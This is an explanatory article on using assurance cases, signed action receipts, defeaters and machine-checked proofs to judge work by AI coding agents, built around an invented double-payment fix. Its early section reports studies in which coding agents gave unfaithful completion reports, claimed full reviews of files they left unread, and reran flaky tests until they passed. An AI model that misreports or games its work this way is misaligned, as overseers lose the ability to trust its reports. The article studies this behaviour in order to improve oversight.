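# Assurance cases and action receipts for AI-assisted engineering

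## Background: coding agents, assurance cases and records of action

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or a change to it has a stated property in a stated setting. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, where an operator must persuade a regulator that a plant is safe enough to run. An action receipt is a signed record that someone else can check later, covering one action or decision by or about an AI agent. Both have become relevant to ordinary software because of coding agents, which are AI systems that edit code, run commands and tests, and report their work as done, with little or no human input at each step. The people who must accept this work often cannot read all of it, so they judge the evidence about it.

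### From request to release

A change to a program usually starts with a request, such as a bug report or a description of a new feature. A developer edits the files and saves the result as a commit, a recorded step in the project's history. Automated tests run the changed code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The developer then opens a pull request, which proposes adding one or more commits to the shared version of the code. Reviewers comment on the changed lines, the developer revises, and the reviewers accept or reject the proposal. If they accept it, the change is merged, meaning it is added to the shared code. A later release delivers that code to users.

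In *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) distinguish five roles of a pull request: it groups changes for testing and merging, gives reviewers a place to inspect them, keeps the reasons for the change, shows who proposed and approved it, and lets outsiders contribute. The reasons and names matter most when something goes wrong months later and someone wants to know why the change was merged. They are also easy to lose. If a developer reviews a change in a conversation with an agent, the pull request may not record that review.

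Agents can now do most of the work between a request and a merge. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) surveys products such as Codex, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, which edit codebases over many steps, run tools and tests, and work through pull requests. Agents also review code, sometimes their own. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey, sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools, in which 47% of 377 engineers and engineering leaders said their organisations rely on coding agents to review what those agents wrote. People generally still make the request and decide whether to merge, but some companies have gone further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) quotes an instruction that StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

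### "Done", "tested" and "reviewed"

An agent finishes a task with a short report, which is often all that anyone reads. The report may claim that work is "done", "tested" or "reviewed", but the agent's own records often fail to support such claims. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from real sessions and compared each with the conversation, commands and results that came before it. In 162 reports (37%), they found at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. An unsupported claim can still be true, so the 37% is the share of reports in which a reader would have relied on something the agent had not established, rather than the share containing false statements.

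In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. In another, an agent pushed a fix and reported the live service "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but on the older version, which was still running. In both cases the passing result was real, but it was not evidence for what the agent claimed.

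Claims of review have the same weakness. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review, all small enough for the model to hold in full. One task, for example, was to decide whether a payments service was ready to ship. In 67.9% of the runs the agent left at least one file entirely unread, and in 80.4% of those runs its final response either claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. Reading selectively can be sensible, but the user needs to know about it, because agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had looked at every file. A file counted as read if the agent had read a single line of it, so even a run with no unread files could have skipped most of the text.

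Admissions of failure seem to be more reliable than claims of completion. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine of the builders' final reports that announced completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that reviewers with limited time should check claims of completion first.

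A reviewer with enough time could catch many of these errors by reading the code and repeating the checks, but many teams have too much code to do this. Agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub in September 2026, more than 40% of the total and up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

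Review has slowed under this load but has not collapsed. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares software firms before and after they adopt coding agents. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the study's November revision, which found that pull requests rose by 35.7% and the time from submission to approval by 56.1%, while bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Most likely, reviewers at these firms still catch problems but spend more and more hours doing so. Woodruff reasonably cautions that the data come from firms that pay for engineering analytics, which are probably more disciplined than most.

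The volume of pull requests has also removed a signal that reviewers used to rely on. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes reviewing for Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine. Opening a pull request there once took enough effort to show that the author cared about the project, but in September one account opened twelve in under three hours.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) draws a more radical conclusion from the same pressure. It argues that agents can meet every stated goal of review at lower cost than people, so human inspection should no longer be mandatory. That may prove right for many routine changes. But dropping human review makes evidence more important, because whoever merges unread code depends completely on knowing that the automated checks ran on the right version and looked for the right fault.

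### A payment that must not happen twice

In an invented example, the head of payments at an online shop learns that some customers have paid twice for one order. Their connection dropped, the shop's app sent the payment again, and the payment service treated the second message as a new purchase. She asks a coding agent to ensure that retrying a payment never creates a second transaction. The agent edits the service so that every payment carries an identifier that stays the same on each retry. If the service has already stored that identifier, it returns the earlier result without charging the customer again. The agent adds a test that sends the same payment twice in a row, runs the test suite, opens a pull request and reports: "Done. Retries no longer create duplicate transactions. All tests pass."

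She cannot tell from this report whether the tests ran on the final version of the code, or what happens if two retries arrive at the same time, before the service has stored the identifier for either.

### Where safety cases come from

Long before software teams faced a similar problem, regulators of dangerous plants had to approve installations too complicated for any inspector to check in full. Explicit safety cases, meaning assurance cases about safety, go back to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Two standard conditions of a British nuclear site licence still legally require the operator to produce safety cases and reassess them periodically, according to guidance from ONR, the country's nuclear regulator.

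Safety cases spread more widely mostly because of an accident on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, fire and explosions destroyed the platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that regulations should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. The UK then introduced such a regime offshore.

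Cullen's reason applies directly to software. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, quotes the inquiry's finding that "Compliance with detailed prescriptive Regulations was not sufficient to ensure safety". Piper Alpha had fire pumps that could start automatically, but on the night of the disaster they were on manual control to protect divers from the water intakes, and nobody managed to reach and start them. An inspector using a checklist could still have recorded that the fire pumps were present.

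A checklist is easy to audit, and two inspectors will usually agree on the result. But it covers only the hazards its writers foresaw, and inspectors check each item separately, so a completed checklist does not explain why a particular plant is safe in the way its staff actually run it. Conditions also change over time. New Zealand's railway worked under prescriptive rules while its owners cut staff, let equipment age and increased traffic, and it became hard to confirm that compliance still meant safety. A safety case requires the operator, who knows the plant best, to write down why it is safe, which gives the regulator a specific argument to challenge.

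Railways elsewhere moved towards arguments and explicit risk assessment. In Britain, the Clapham rail disaster, also in 1988, added to the pressure that Piper Alpha had created. Since July 2012, European rules have required any significant change to a major railway system to be assessed by a common method, according to Risktec's *Regulatory reform*. Because the rule applies to a change rather than a whole railway, the assessment closely resembles the decision to merge a pull request.

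Aviation has been slower to adopt safety cases. Zotov noted in 2021 that regulators had not yet widely required them, although some operators had started using them voluntarily. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, relies largely on prescribed activities, with stricter test coverage for more critical code. Zotov also warns that every accident shows that a safety case has failed in some way. The written argument can be wrong or go out of date.

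An assurance case applies the same method to properties other than safety, such as the absence of duplicate transactions. The method has to be adapted for software, because an oil company can spend months on the case for one platform, while a software team may merge dozens of changes in a day. At that pace, machines have to produce and check much of the evidence, and a reader must be able to tell which version of the code a result applies to and who vouches for it.

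### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash can identify a version. It is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data of any length. The same data always give the same hash, and even a tiny edit gives a completely different one. With the widely used method SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Every SHA-256 hash is 64 characters long, even the hash of an entire codebase. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

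Git, which most software projects use to keep their history, names each commit by a hash of its contents and its place in that history. A test result that includes this name therefore identifies one exact version. If the agent changes a single character of the payment service after the test run and commits again, the new commit's name will visibly differ from the one in the test result.

A hash cannot show who made it, because anyone who alters a file can compute a new hash for the altered version. A digital signature solves this problem with a pair of keys. The signer uses a secret key to compute a value from the message's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that value.

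In a toy version of the RSA signature method, the public key is the pair (33, 3), the secret key is 7, and the message's hash is 4.

- To sign, raise 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and take the remainder after division by 33. The signature is 16.
- To check, raise 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and take the remainder after division by 33. The answer is 4, which matches the hash.

If someone alters the message so that its hash becomes 5, the check still gives 4 and fails. At this size anyone could work out the secret key, since 33 is 3 times 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits.

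A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this message, but not that the message is true. If an agent holds a key and signs "all tests pass" without running any tests, the signature will still be valid.

### Logs, receipts, evidence and arguments

Discussions of agent oversight often use four words loosely, and the payment change helps to separate them.

| | What it is | In the payment example | What it leaves open |
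|---|---|---|---|
| Log | A running list of events that a program writes as it works | The agent's session, with each file it opened and each command it ran | Whether anyone has edited or shortened the list since |
| Receipt | A signed record of one action or decision | A statement, signed by the build server, that the test suite ran on this commit and passed | Whether those tests have anything to do with double charging |
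| Evidence | A recorded result that someone offers in support of a claim | The result of the test that sends one payment twice | Whether that result is enough for the word "never" |
| Argument | The reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim | The service stores each identifier before it charges, so a later retry always finds it | Whether the reasoning covers every kind of retry |

The rows are easy to confuse because a single test run can appear in all of them. It produces lines in the log, a server may sign a receipt for it, and the result becomes evidence once somebody uses it to support a claim. Koch makes the same distinction for traces, the detailed logs that agent platforms keep, noting that a trace can be authentic and still fail to establish the claim at issue. Conversely, a sound test with no signature may be excellent evidence for the engineer who watched it run but worth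 little to an auditor six months later.

For the head of payments, the weak point is the argument from the test result to the claim about retries. Suppose the log is complete, the signature on the receipt is valid and the test passed on the final commit. She then knows that, in that test, a second attempt made after the first did not charge the customer again. But the request was that a retry *never* creates a second transaction, and the test does not show what happens when both attempts arrive at the same time.

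## How an assurance case is built

Someone has to write down the steps that connect "this test passed" to "a retry never creates a second transaction". An assurance case sets out these steps as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it, and recorded results at the bottom. A reader who doubts the main claim can then find the exact step to dispute.

### From the top claim to the evidence

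SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which a working group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club maintains, gives a method in six steps. For the payment change, they might go like this:

1. State the top claim as a full sentence that can be true or false. "Retry safety" is only a topic, whereas "Retrying a payment never creates a second transaction" is a claim.
2. Say where the claim applies and what its words mean. The head of payments names the exact commit and defines a retry as any repeat of a payment request by the shop's app. A customer who gives up and places the order again from scratch falls outside this definition, and the identifier would not catch that duplicate, because a new order gets a new identifier.
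3. Choose a strategy for splitting the claim. She could split it by kind of retry, such as immediate, delayed or simultaneous. Or she could follow a request along its route, from the app through the payment service to the card processor. The route is safer, because she can list every stop on it, whereas someone can always think of another kind of retry.
4. Write down what the strategy depends on. Following the route works only if nothing else charges customers. A nightly job that resubmits failed payments would bypass the whole argument.
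5. Write the subclaims, and split any that are still too broad to check.
6. Attach evidence to each claim at the bottom of the tree.

The standard also describes how to work upwards from existing evidence. This is useful for finding out what the evidence shows, but the top claim should still come from the request. Coding agents usually deliver test results along with the code, so it is tempting to start from those. If the head of payments started from the agent's passing test, the resulting claim would be narrower, covering only retries that arrive one after another.

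### Toulmin's account of argument

The form of an assurance case goes back to *The Uses of Argument* (1958), by the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin. He thought formal logic was a poor guide to how people justify claims in practice, and he took arguments in court as his model. In his layout, a claim rests on grounds, the facts offered for it. A warrant is a general statement that permits the step from the grounds to the claim, and backing supports the warrant if someone doubts it. A qualifier, such as "presumably", shows how strong the claim is. A rebuttal gives conditions under which the claim would fail.

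The agent's report on the payment change contained a claim (retries no longer create duplicates) and grounds (all tests pass), but no warrant connecting the two. The warrant would have to be something like "a service that passes these tests handles every kind of retry correctly". Anyone who merges the change because of the report is relying on that statement, though few engineers would endorse it.

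An assurance case chains together many steps of the kind Toulmin's layout describes, so that the claim of one step serves as grounds for the next one up. *Ethical Assurance* (2021), a guide to such cases for data-driven technologies, acknowledges that a team writing the warrant last may construct its reasoning to suit the evidence it happens to have. The guide still recommends writing the warrant out, because otherwise nobody can judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

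### Two notations

Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, with Toulmin's work as a major influence. The consultancy Adelard developed the main alternative, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). Both represent the case as a diagram of boxes and arrows.

| Role in the case | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that is true or false | Goal, a rectangle | Claim |
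| The reasoning that connects a claim to those below it | Strategy, a parallelogram | Argument |
| A reference to a recorded result | Solution, a circle | Evidence |
| The scope of a claim, or the meaning of its words | Context, a rounded box | The wording of the claim, or a note beside it |
| A statement that the author accepts without support | Assumption, an oval marked A | A side claim with no evidence below it |
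| The reason for choosing a claim or strategy | Justification, an oval marked J | The text of the argument |
| A branch that the author has not finished | A hollow diamond under the element | A claim with nothing below it |

GSN has two kinds of arrow. A solid-headed arrow means "supported by" and leads from a claim to its subclaims or evidence. A hollow-headed arrow means "in the context of" and leads to a context, assumption or justification. The arrows may not form a loop, since a claim would then support itself. A context or assumption applies to the whole branch below the element it is attached to, while a justification applies only to that element. An assumption near the top of a diagram can therefore affect dozens of claims, so a reviewer should probably check the top assumptions first.

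CAE has fewer elements than GSN and relies more on its argument box, which has to explain why the subclaims are enough. The equivalent box in GSN, the strategy, is optional and only describes the reasoning, because linking a goal to two subgoals already asserts that the two are sufficient. In practice, the choice of notation matters less than whether someone writes the reasoning down, and SCSC states that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true.

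### A shared format and an international standard

A diagram is hard for software to process because its boxes refer to documents stored elsewhere, and two claims may use the same word in different senses. The Object Management Group, an industry consortium, addressed this with the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM). A metamodel specifies which elements a model may contain and how they may connect. *ACCESS* (2024) explains that SACM has separate packages for terms, for artifacts such as test reports, and for arguments, and that any element can cite another. A team could define "retry" once and have every claim refer to that definition.

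*Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) provides rules for converting GSN and CAE cases into SACM. In SCSC's own mapping, a GSN assumption becomes a claim labelled "assumed", and a justification becomes one labelled "axiomatic". A program could then list everything the case's authors took for granted. In 2024, however, *ACCESS* reported that no tool yet supported complete cases of the kind SACM makes possible.

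The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 requires a case to contain at least a top claim, an argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. It does not prescribe a notation, which lets organisations compare cases written in different styles. It also does not set requirements for the quality of the contents, so a case with poor evidence can still conform.

### Assurance 2.0

The arrows in a GSN or CAE diagram can hide loose reasoning. Three subclaims may make their parent claim likely without guaranteeing it, and the diagram looks the same either way. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, proposed stricter rules that expose such gaps. Authors build the case from only five kinds of step:

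- Evidence incorporation leads from a recorded result to a claim about what it directly shows, such as "the test suite passed on this commit".
- Concretion replaces a vague claim with a precise one, such as "payments are retry-safe" with "each payment creates at most one transaction".
- Decomposition splits a claim into claims about parts, such as the app, the service and the card processor.
- Substitution carries a claim from one thing to an equivalent one, such as from the build that the team tested to the build that it releases.
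- Calculation derives one value from others, such as a system's failure rate from the rates of its components.

Each reasoning step should be deductive, meaning that the parent claim must be true if everything below it is true. This usually requires a side claim stating why the step is valid. A side claim serves the same purpose as Toulmin's warrant, but as a claim it needs its own evidence. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a test process is sound if the procedure and the means of judging the results are sound, and the tested software is the actual software. The side claim is that nothing else could make the process unsound. While a case is unfinished, authors can mark a gap with a side claim that reads "something missing here". It has no evidence below it, so the gap stays visible until someone resolves it.

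A result is evidence for a claim only if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. The agent's test of two attempts in a row is therefore not evidence that the service handles simultaneous retries correctly, since it would pass whether or not the service did. Careless wording can also conceal failures. Bloomfield and Rushby replace "Passed N tests" with a claim of N successes in succession and no other failures, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way do not count. The correction is just as useful for coding agents, which can rerun an unreliable test until it passes.

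Authors must also search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt some part of the case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types by what they attack:

- A rebutting defeater gives a reason why a claim might be false, such as a bank statement that shows two charges for one order.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for example because a test ran on an older commit.
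- An undercutting defeater attacks the step between them, as simultaneous retries do for the step from the agent's test to the word "never".

Bloomfield and Rushby use "undercutting" for doubts about either the evidence or the step. The people building a case have to answer each defeater. They can show that the doubt is mistaken, or change the system or the case so that it no longer applies. They can also examine a remaining doubt and consciously decide to accept it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this to a claim that monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within one day. As an illustration, it accepts the doubt about timing as minor, but it notes that practitioners have to set the threshold for such decisions themselves.

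People tend to look for confirmation of a case they have written, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a different team write a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. That team's job is easier because it needs only one strong defeater.

A defeater is useful to later readers only if they can tell what became of it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and derives 16 criteria for documenting one. The record should include who raised the doubt and how, which version and component it concerns, the limits of the answer, any remaining risk, and what should cause the team to reopen the question. It should also keep rejected challenges, so that the next reviewer does not start from nothing. The researchers have so far tried the format on only two systems and have not studied how other people use it.

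The same methods can apply to a coding agent as well as to its changes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a trial safety case for the use of a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. One branch covers harm through the company's product code, and another covers harm by other routes. Its claim is that a case for deployment could be made once the specified controls and evidence exist, not that the agent is safe to deploy now. That claim fits the decision the trial case was written for, which was whether to fund further work.

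### The argument for the payment change

The head of payments can now write out the full argument. Each indented item supports or qualifies the item it sits under, except that the defeater D1 challenges the claim above it and G4 answers D1.

```
G1  Claim: Retrying a payment never creates a second transaction.
    C1  Context: The payment service at the commit proposed for merging.
        A retry is any repeat of a payment request by the shop's app.
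    S1  Strategy: Follow a request from the app, through the service,
        to the card processor.
        A1  Assumption: The card processor creates a transaction only
            when the service asks, and at most one per request.
        G2  Claim: Every retry carries the same identifier as the
            first attempt.
            E1  Evidence: A test that cuts the app's connection during
                a payment and compares the identifiers it sends.
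        G3  Claim: The service sends at most one charge request
            per identifier.
            E2  Evidence: The agent's test that sends the same payment
                twice in a row.
            D1  Defeater: Two attempts that arrive together may both
                find no stored identifier, and both charge.
                G4  Answer: The database accepts each identifier only
                    once, and the service sends one charge request
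                    only after the database has accepted it.
                    E3  Evidence: A test that sends 10,000 pairs of
                        attempts at the same moment.
```

To answer the defeater, the agent changes the code as well as the document. It adds a uniqueness rule that makes the database reject duplicate identifiers, so only one attempt can proceed to the charge.

The three parts of the strategy form a deductive argument. If every retry carries the same identifier, the service sends at most one charge request per identifier, and the card processor behaves as assumed, no retry can create a second transaction. Any remaining doubt must be about one of those parts. Under Assurance 2.0, the assumption about the processor would become a side claim that needs evidence, such as a list of every program that holds a key to the processor's account.

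A service that refused every payment would also satisfy the top claim, because the case covers only the property stated in that claim. The head of payments needs a separate claim, with its own evidence, that legitimate payments still go through.

### Where a machine-checked proof fits

The test of 10,000 pairs of simultaneous attempts might never produce a collision, because two attempts collide only if they reach the database within a very short interval. A machine-checked proof can cover all possible orders of arrival. An engineer or an AI system describes the service in a formal language, states the property and writes a proof. A small program, such as the Lean proof checker, then verifies every step.

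The proof appears in the tree as evidence below G3, the claim that the service sends at most one charge request per identifier. It directly shows that, in the formal model, no order of arrival leads to two charge requests with the same identifier. Extending this result to customers' bank accounts requires a substitution step, from the model to the running service, and several statements about the environment that the proof cannot supply.

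| What the conclusion still depends on | How it could fail | Other evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The formal property captures what the head of payments asked for | It counts charges per identifier, but the app issues a new identifier after a restart | A review by someone who knows how the app retries |
| The model matches the code | A networking library resends a charge request that times out, and the model omits this | Tests that run the model and the service on the same inputs and compare the results |
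| The database enforces its uniqueness rule | A backup database takes over before it has received the latest identifiers | A test that shuts down the main database during a payment |
| The card processor creates at most one transaction per request | The processor has a fault of its own | The processor's documentation, and a daily comparison of charges with orders |

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) draws the same boundary for agents that act on someone's behalf. In its system, an agent must submit a proof with every action, and a program called the Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is valid. In one example, a travel agent's AI books a trip for a family with a budget of 2,000 euros and must prove that each booking, fees included, stays within it. The guarantee holds even if the agent is malicious, but it depends on the proof checker, the Airlock's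 software and the formal descriptions of what each tool does. If the description of the booking tool left out a fee, the family could pay more than 2,000 euros even with a valid proof.

For the payment service, a proof would probably be worth the effort, since simultaneous retries are hard to test and mistakes in handling them are expensive. The other tests would still be needed, because most of the remaining risk would lie in the database configuration and the card processor, where testing and monitoring are more informative than proof.

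### Language models as authors and reviewers

Writing a tree like this for every change would take more time than most teams have, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026), an agent drafted 70 cases for a wildfire-monitoring device, covering seven requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The agent searched the manufacturer's design documents, test reports and internal records, then wrote claims, arguments and evidence items. Of the 356 evidence items, 307 (86%) cited a source. The other 49 may be due to missing documentation, which a manufacturer would want to know about before an audit. But the 86% does not measure whether the cited sources support the claims.

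To check support automatically, the researchers trained a small language model to judge whether one statement follows from another. Its best version was 88% accurate on records from an outside auditor, but that test had only 24 pairs of statements. The product's owner, who is also a co-author, reviewed a sample of that version's judgements and agreed with 42% of them. This is too little evidence to justify letting such a checker approve a case.

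In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) compare two collections of cases generated by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with human ones. They conclude that the model reproduced content better than structure. In the two collections, 99% and 75% of the items in the human cases had a counterpart in the generated ones, but the connections between items matched poorly, with scores of 0.18 and 0.50 out of 1.

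The finding about content is doubtful. The method pairs each human item with the most similar generated item still available, and its definition sets no minimum similarity. A high percentage may therefore mean only that the model wrote enough items. In the collection with the 75% result, generated cases averaged 17 items and human cases 24, a ratio of 71%. The average text similarity was very low in both collections. The structure scores rely on the same pairing, so they may be too harsh. A more dependable result is that an automated classifier told generated cases from human ones with a score of about 0.94 out of 1, although a difference in style does not make either kind worse.

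Finding defeaters is a more promising task for a model, because a bad suggestion wastes some of a reviewer's time, while a false claim in a finished case can mislead everyone who relies on it. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) examined 171 defeaters that a language model produced for two large cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's particle collider. One useful suggestion was that the CERN case relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam loss.

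Two experts had rated each defeater on whether it identified a specific flaw, its location and a reason for concern. Rohlinger and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of ratings on which the experts agreed, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. When rating the reasons given in the cruise control case, the experts agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Chance would give about 57%, so kappa was slightly negative. Across both cases and all three questions, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. Each expert gave the top mark to at least two thirds of the reasons in the cruise control case, but they did not agree on which ones deserved it.

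The researchers then trained an automatic rater on the defeaters where the experts had agreed, which are presumably the easier examples, and it reached an average score of 0.84 out of 1. A consistent rater would save time, but agreement with two experts who often disagree with each other is weak evidence that it can identify the defeaters that matter.

Models can also review a finished case. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review four human-written GSN cases against four criteria: whether the argument is understandable, whether its structure is correct, whether its wording is complete and clear, and whether the reasoning stands up to criticism. They used three styles of prompt and ran each combination five times, for a total of 960 reviews. One of the researchers rated every review for coherence, usefulness and detail, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Clear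 instructions made a large difference. With a plain request, the four models' averages ranged from 2.92 to 3.59, while the best combination, DeepSeek-R1 with step-by-step instructions and an example review, averaged 1.95.

The models made errors that matter in a safety argument. In a case for a drug infusion pump, DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified that a claim about preventing overdoses had no support. Gemini 2.0 Flash identified the same problem but wrongly flagged a claim about underdoses as unsupported too. All four models missed some unsupported claims, and their assessments of how good a case was often differed.

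These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably make fewer such mistakes. But the models also raised false alarms about claims that relied on outside documents, because nobody had given them those documents. A stronger model would face the same problem unless it could open the evidence itself.

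## How to tell whether an assurance case is strong enough

When a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, the RAF had a signed-off safety case concluding that the Nimrod was safe. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

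Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), described how the safety case was produced. The Ministry of Defence outsourced it entirely to the aircraft's manufacturer, which took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods at their base had any part in it, and few of them knew it existed. The case was treated as complete after a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, still lacked proper mitigation.

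The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to the review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Writing the safety case then became a paperwork exercise. People could easily make the same assumption about a payment service that has run for years without complaints.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Many gave minor hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, or described an old aircraft as designed rather than in its current condition. Auditors tended to check the process rather than the content. Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, heard the same complaint from a former railway inspector when he investigated the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. The inspector said auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case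 was adequate.

The review recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", because their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. It said the armed services should write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and keep them short, easy to understand and proportionate to the risk. At the online shop, the support staff who refund duplicate charges probably know of failures that neither the head of payments nor the agent has considered, so she should show them the argument before she relies on it.

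### Arguing for the answer one wants

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a more basic objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to read ambiguous results in its favour. This confirmation bias affects honest people too. Leveson would have analysts look for ways the system could cause harm instead. Haddon-Cave gave a similar warning about Goal Structuring Notation, in which the top goal is already the answer the author hopes to reach. In the payment case, almost every box below the top claim is there to support it.

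Defenders of assurance cases acknowledge the danger and try to counter it. Authors can search for defeaters, or ask another team to argue the opposite, as Bloomfield and Rushby suggest. This worked for the payment change, where the doubt about simultaneous retries led to a code fix. But a team close to a deadline can fill its records with doubts that are easy to answer.

Independent review can help if the reviewer has enough time, access and skill. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* notes that the Nimrod project had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ. The errors still got through. Haddon-Cave cites a list of common traps by Tim Kelly, a York researcher who helped develop Goal Structuring Notation. One trap is a team with people who can write a safety case but nobody who can challenge it.

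Another of Kelly's traps is the "apologetic" safety case, whose writers explain away a flaw because a redesign would be too expensive. Avoiding this trap is the main reason to write the argument early, while the design can still be changed to fix a gap in the argument. Coding agents make the expense a weaker excuse, since an agent may be able to rework the payment service in an hour. Writing the argument early still matters, because people who have already seen "all tests pass" will find it harder to ask what the tests left out.

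Leveson's objection is stronger against a case written at the end of a project, when someone needs approval, than against the format itself. The Nimrod's safety case left risks unresolved, including the fatal one, but a hazard analysis by the same people, who already believed the aircraft was safe, might well have done the same.

### What is known about whether they work

There is little data to settle this dispute. Leveson pointed out that most papers on safety cases explained how to write one or gave the author's opinion, and did not test whether safety cases worked.

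NASA later sponsored studies by David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill. The first, in 2015, described how practitioners build and evaluate assurance cases. For the second, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), they surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven claimed benefits of assurance cases and set out the evidence for and against each. Most of this evidence is experience and expert judgement. It includes plausible reasons why a case might help, but no estimate of how many accidents or faults cases prevent.

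Accident records cannot easily show whether safety cases work, because industries often adopt them after a disaster, when they are changing many other things. After Piper Alpha, for example, Britain also moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator, so a later fall in accidents would not show which change had worked.

Software teams could run a much better experiment by planting known faults in a few hundred changes, giving half the reviewers an assurance case and the other half the same test results with a checklist, and comparing the outcomes. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (Britto, 2026) suggests suitable measures for evaluating automated assurance, including false assurance, defects found, cost, and the delay in restoring assurance after a change. Until someone runs such an experiment at scale, the main reason to use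 assurance cases is that they make an argument easier to challenge. That is a reasonable ground for using them, but it does not justify much confidence in a finished one.

### Putting a number on confidence

Several researchers have proposed calculating confidence from the case itself. An assessor gives each item at the bottom of the tree a probability, and a formula combines these into a probability for the top claim.

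Combining doubts about the parts of an argument is sometimes fairly safe. All three parts of the payment argument must hold. If the head of payments has a 5% doubt about each, the chance that at least one fails is at most 15%, however the failures are related, and 14.3% if they are independent.

The 5% figures are harder to defend. In the study by Rohlinger and colleagues, two experts rating defeaters sometimes agreed no more often than chance would predict, and there is little reason to expect better agreement on probabilities.

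A formula can also hide a fatal gap. If it averages the confidence in the three parts, and these are 99%, 99% and zero, the result is 66% even though the argument has failed. Counting answered defeaters has a similar problem, because a team that answered nine trivial doubts but ignored the one about simultaneous retries would score 90%.

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), by NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, examines the published proposals. The proposals usually included one example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer, but the methods had rarely been tested by experiment or against historical cases. Graydon and Holloway showed that the techniques can also give implausible results, and concluded that they need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system is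 fit for service. Britto likewise warns against reducing a body of evidence to one score too early.

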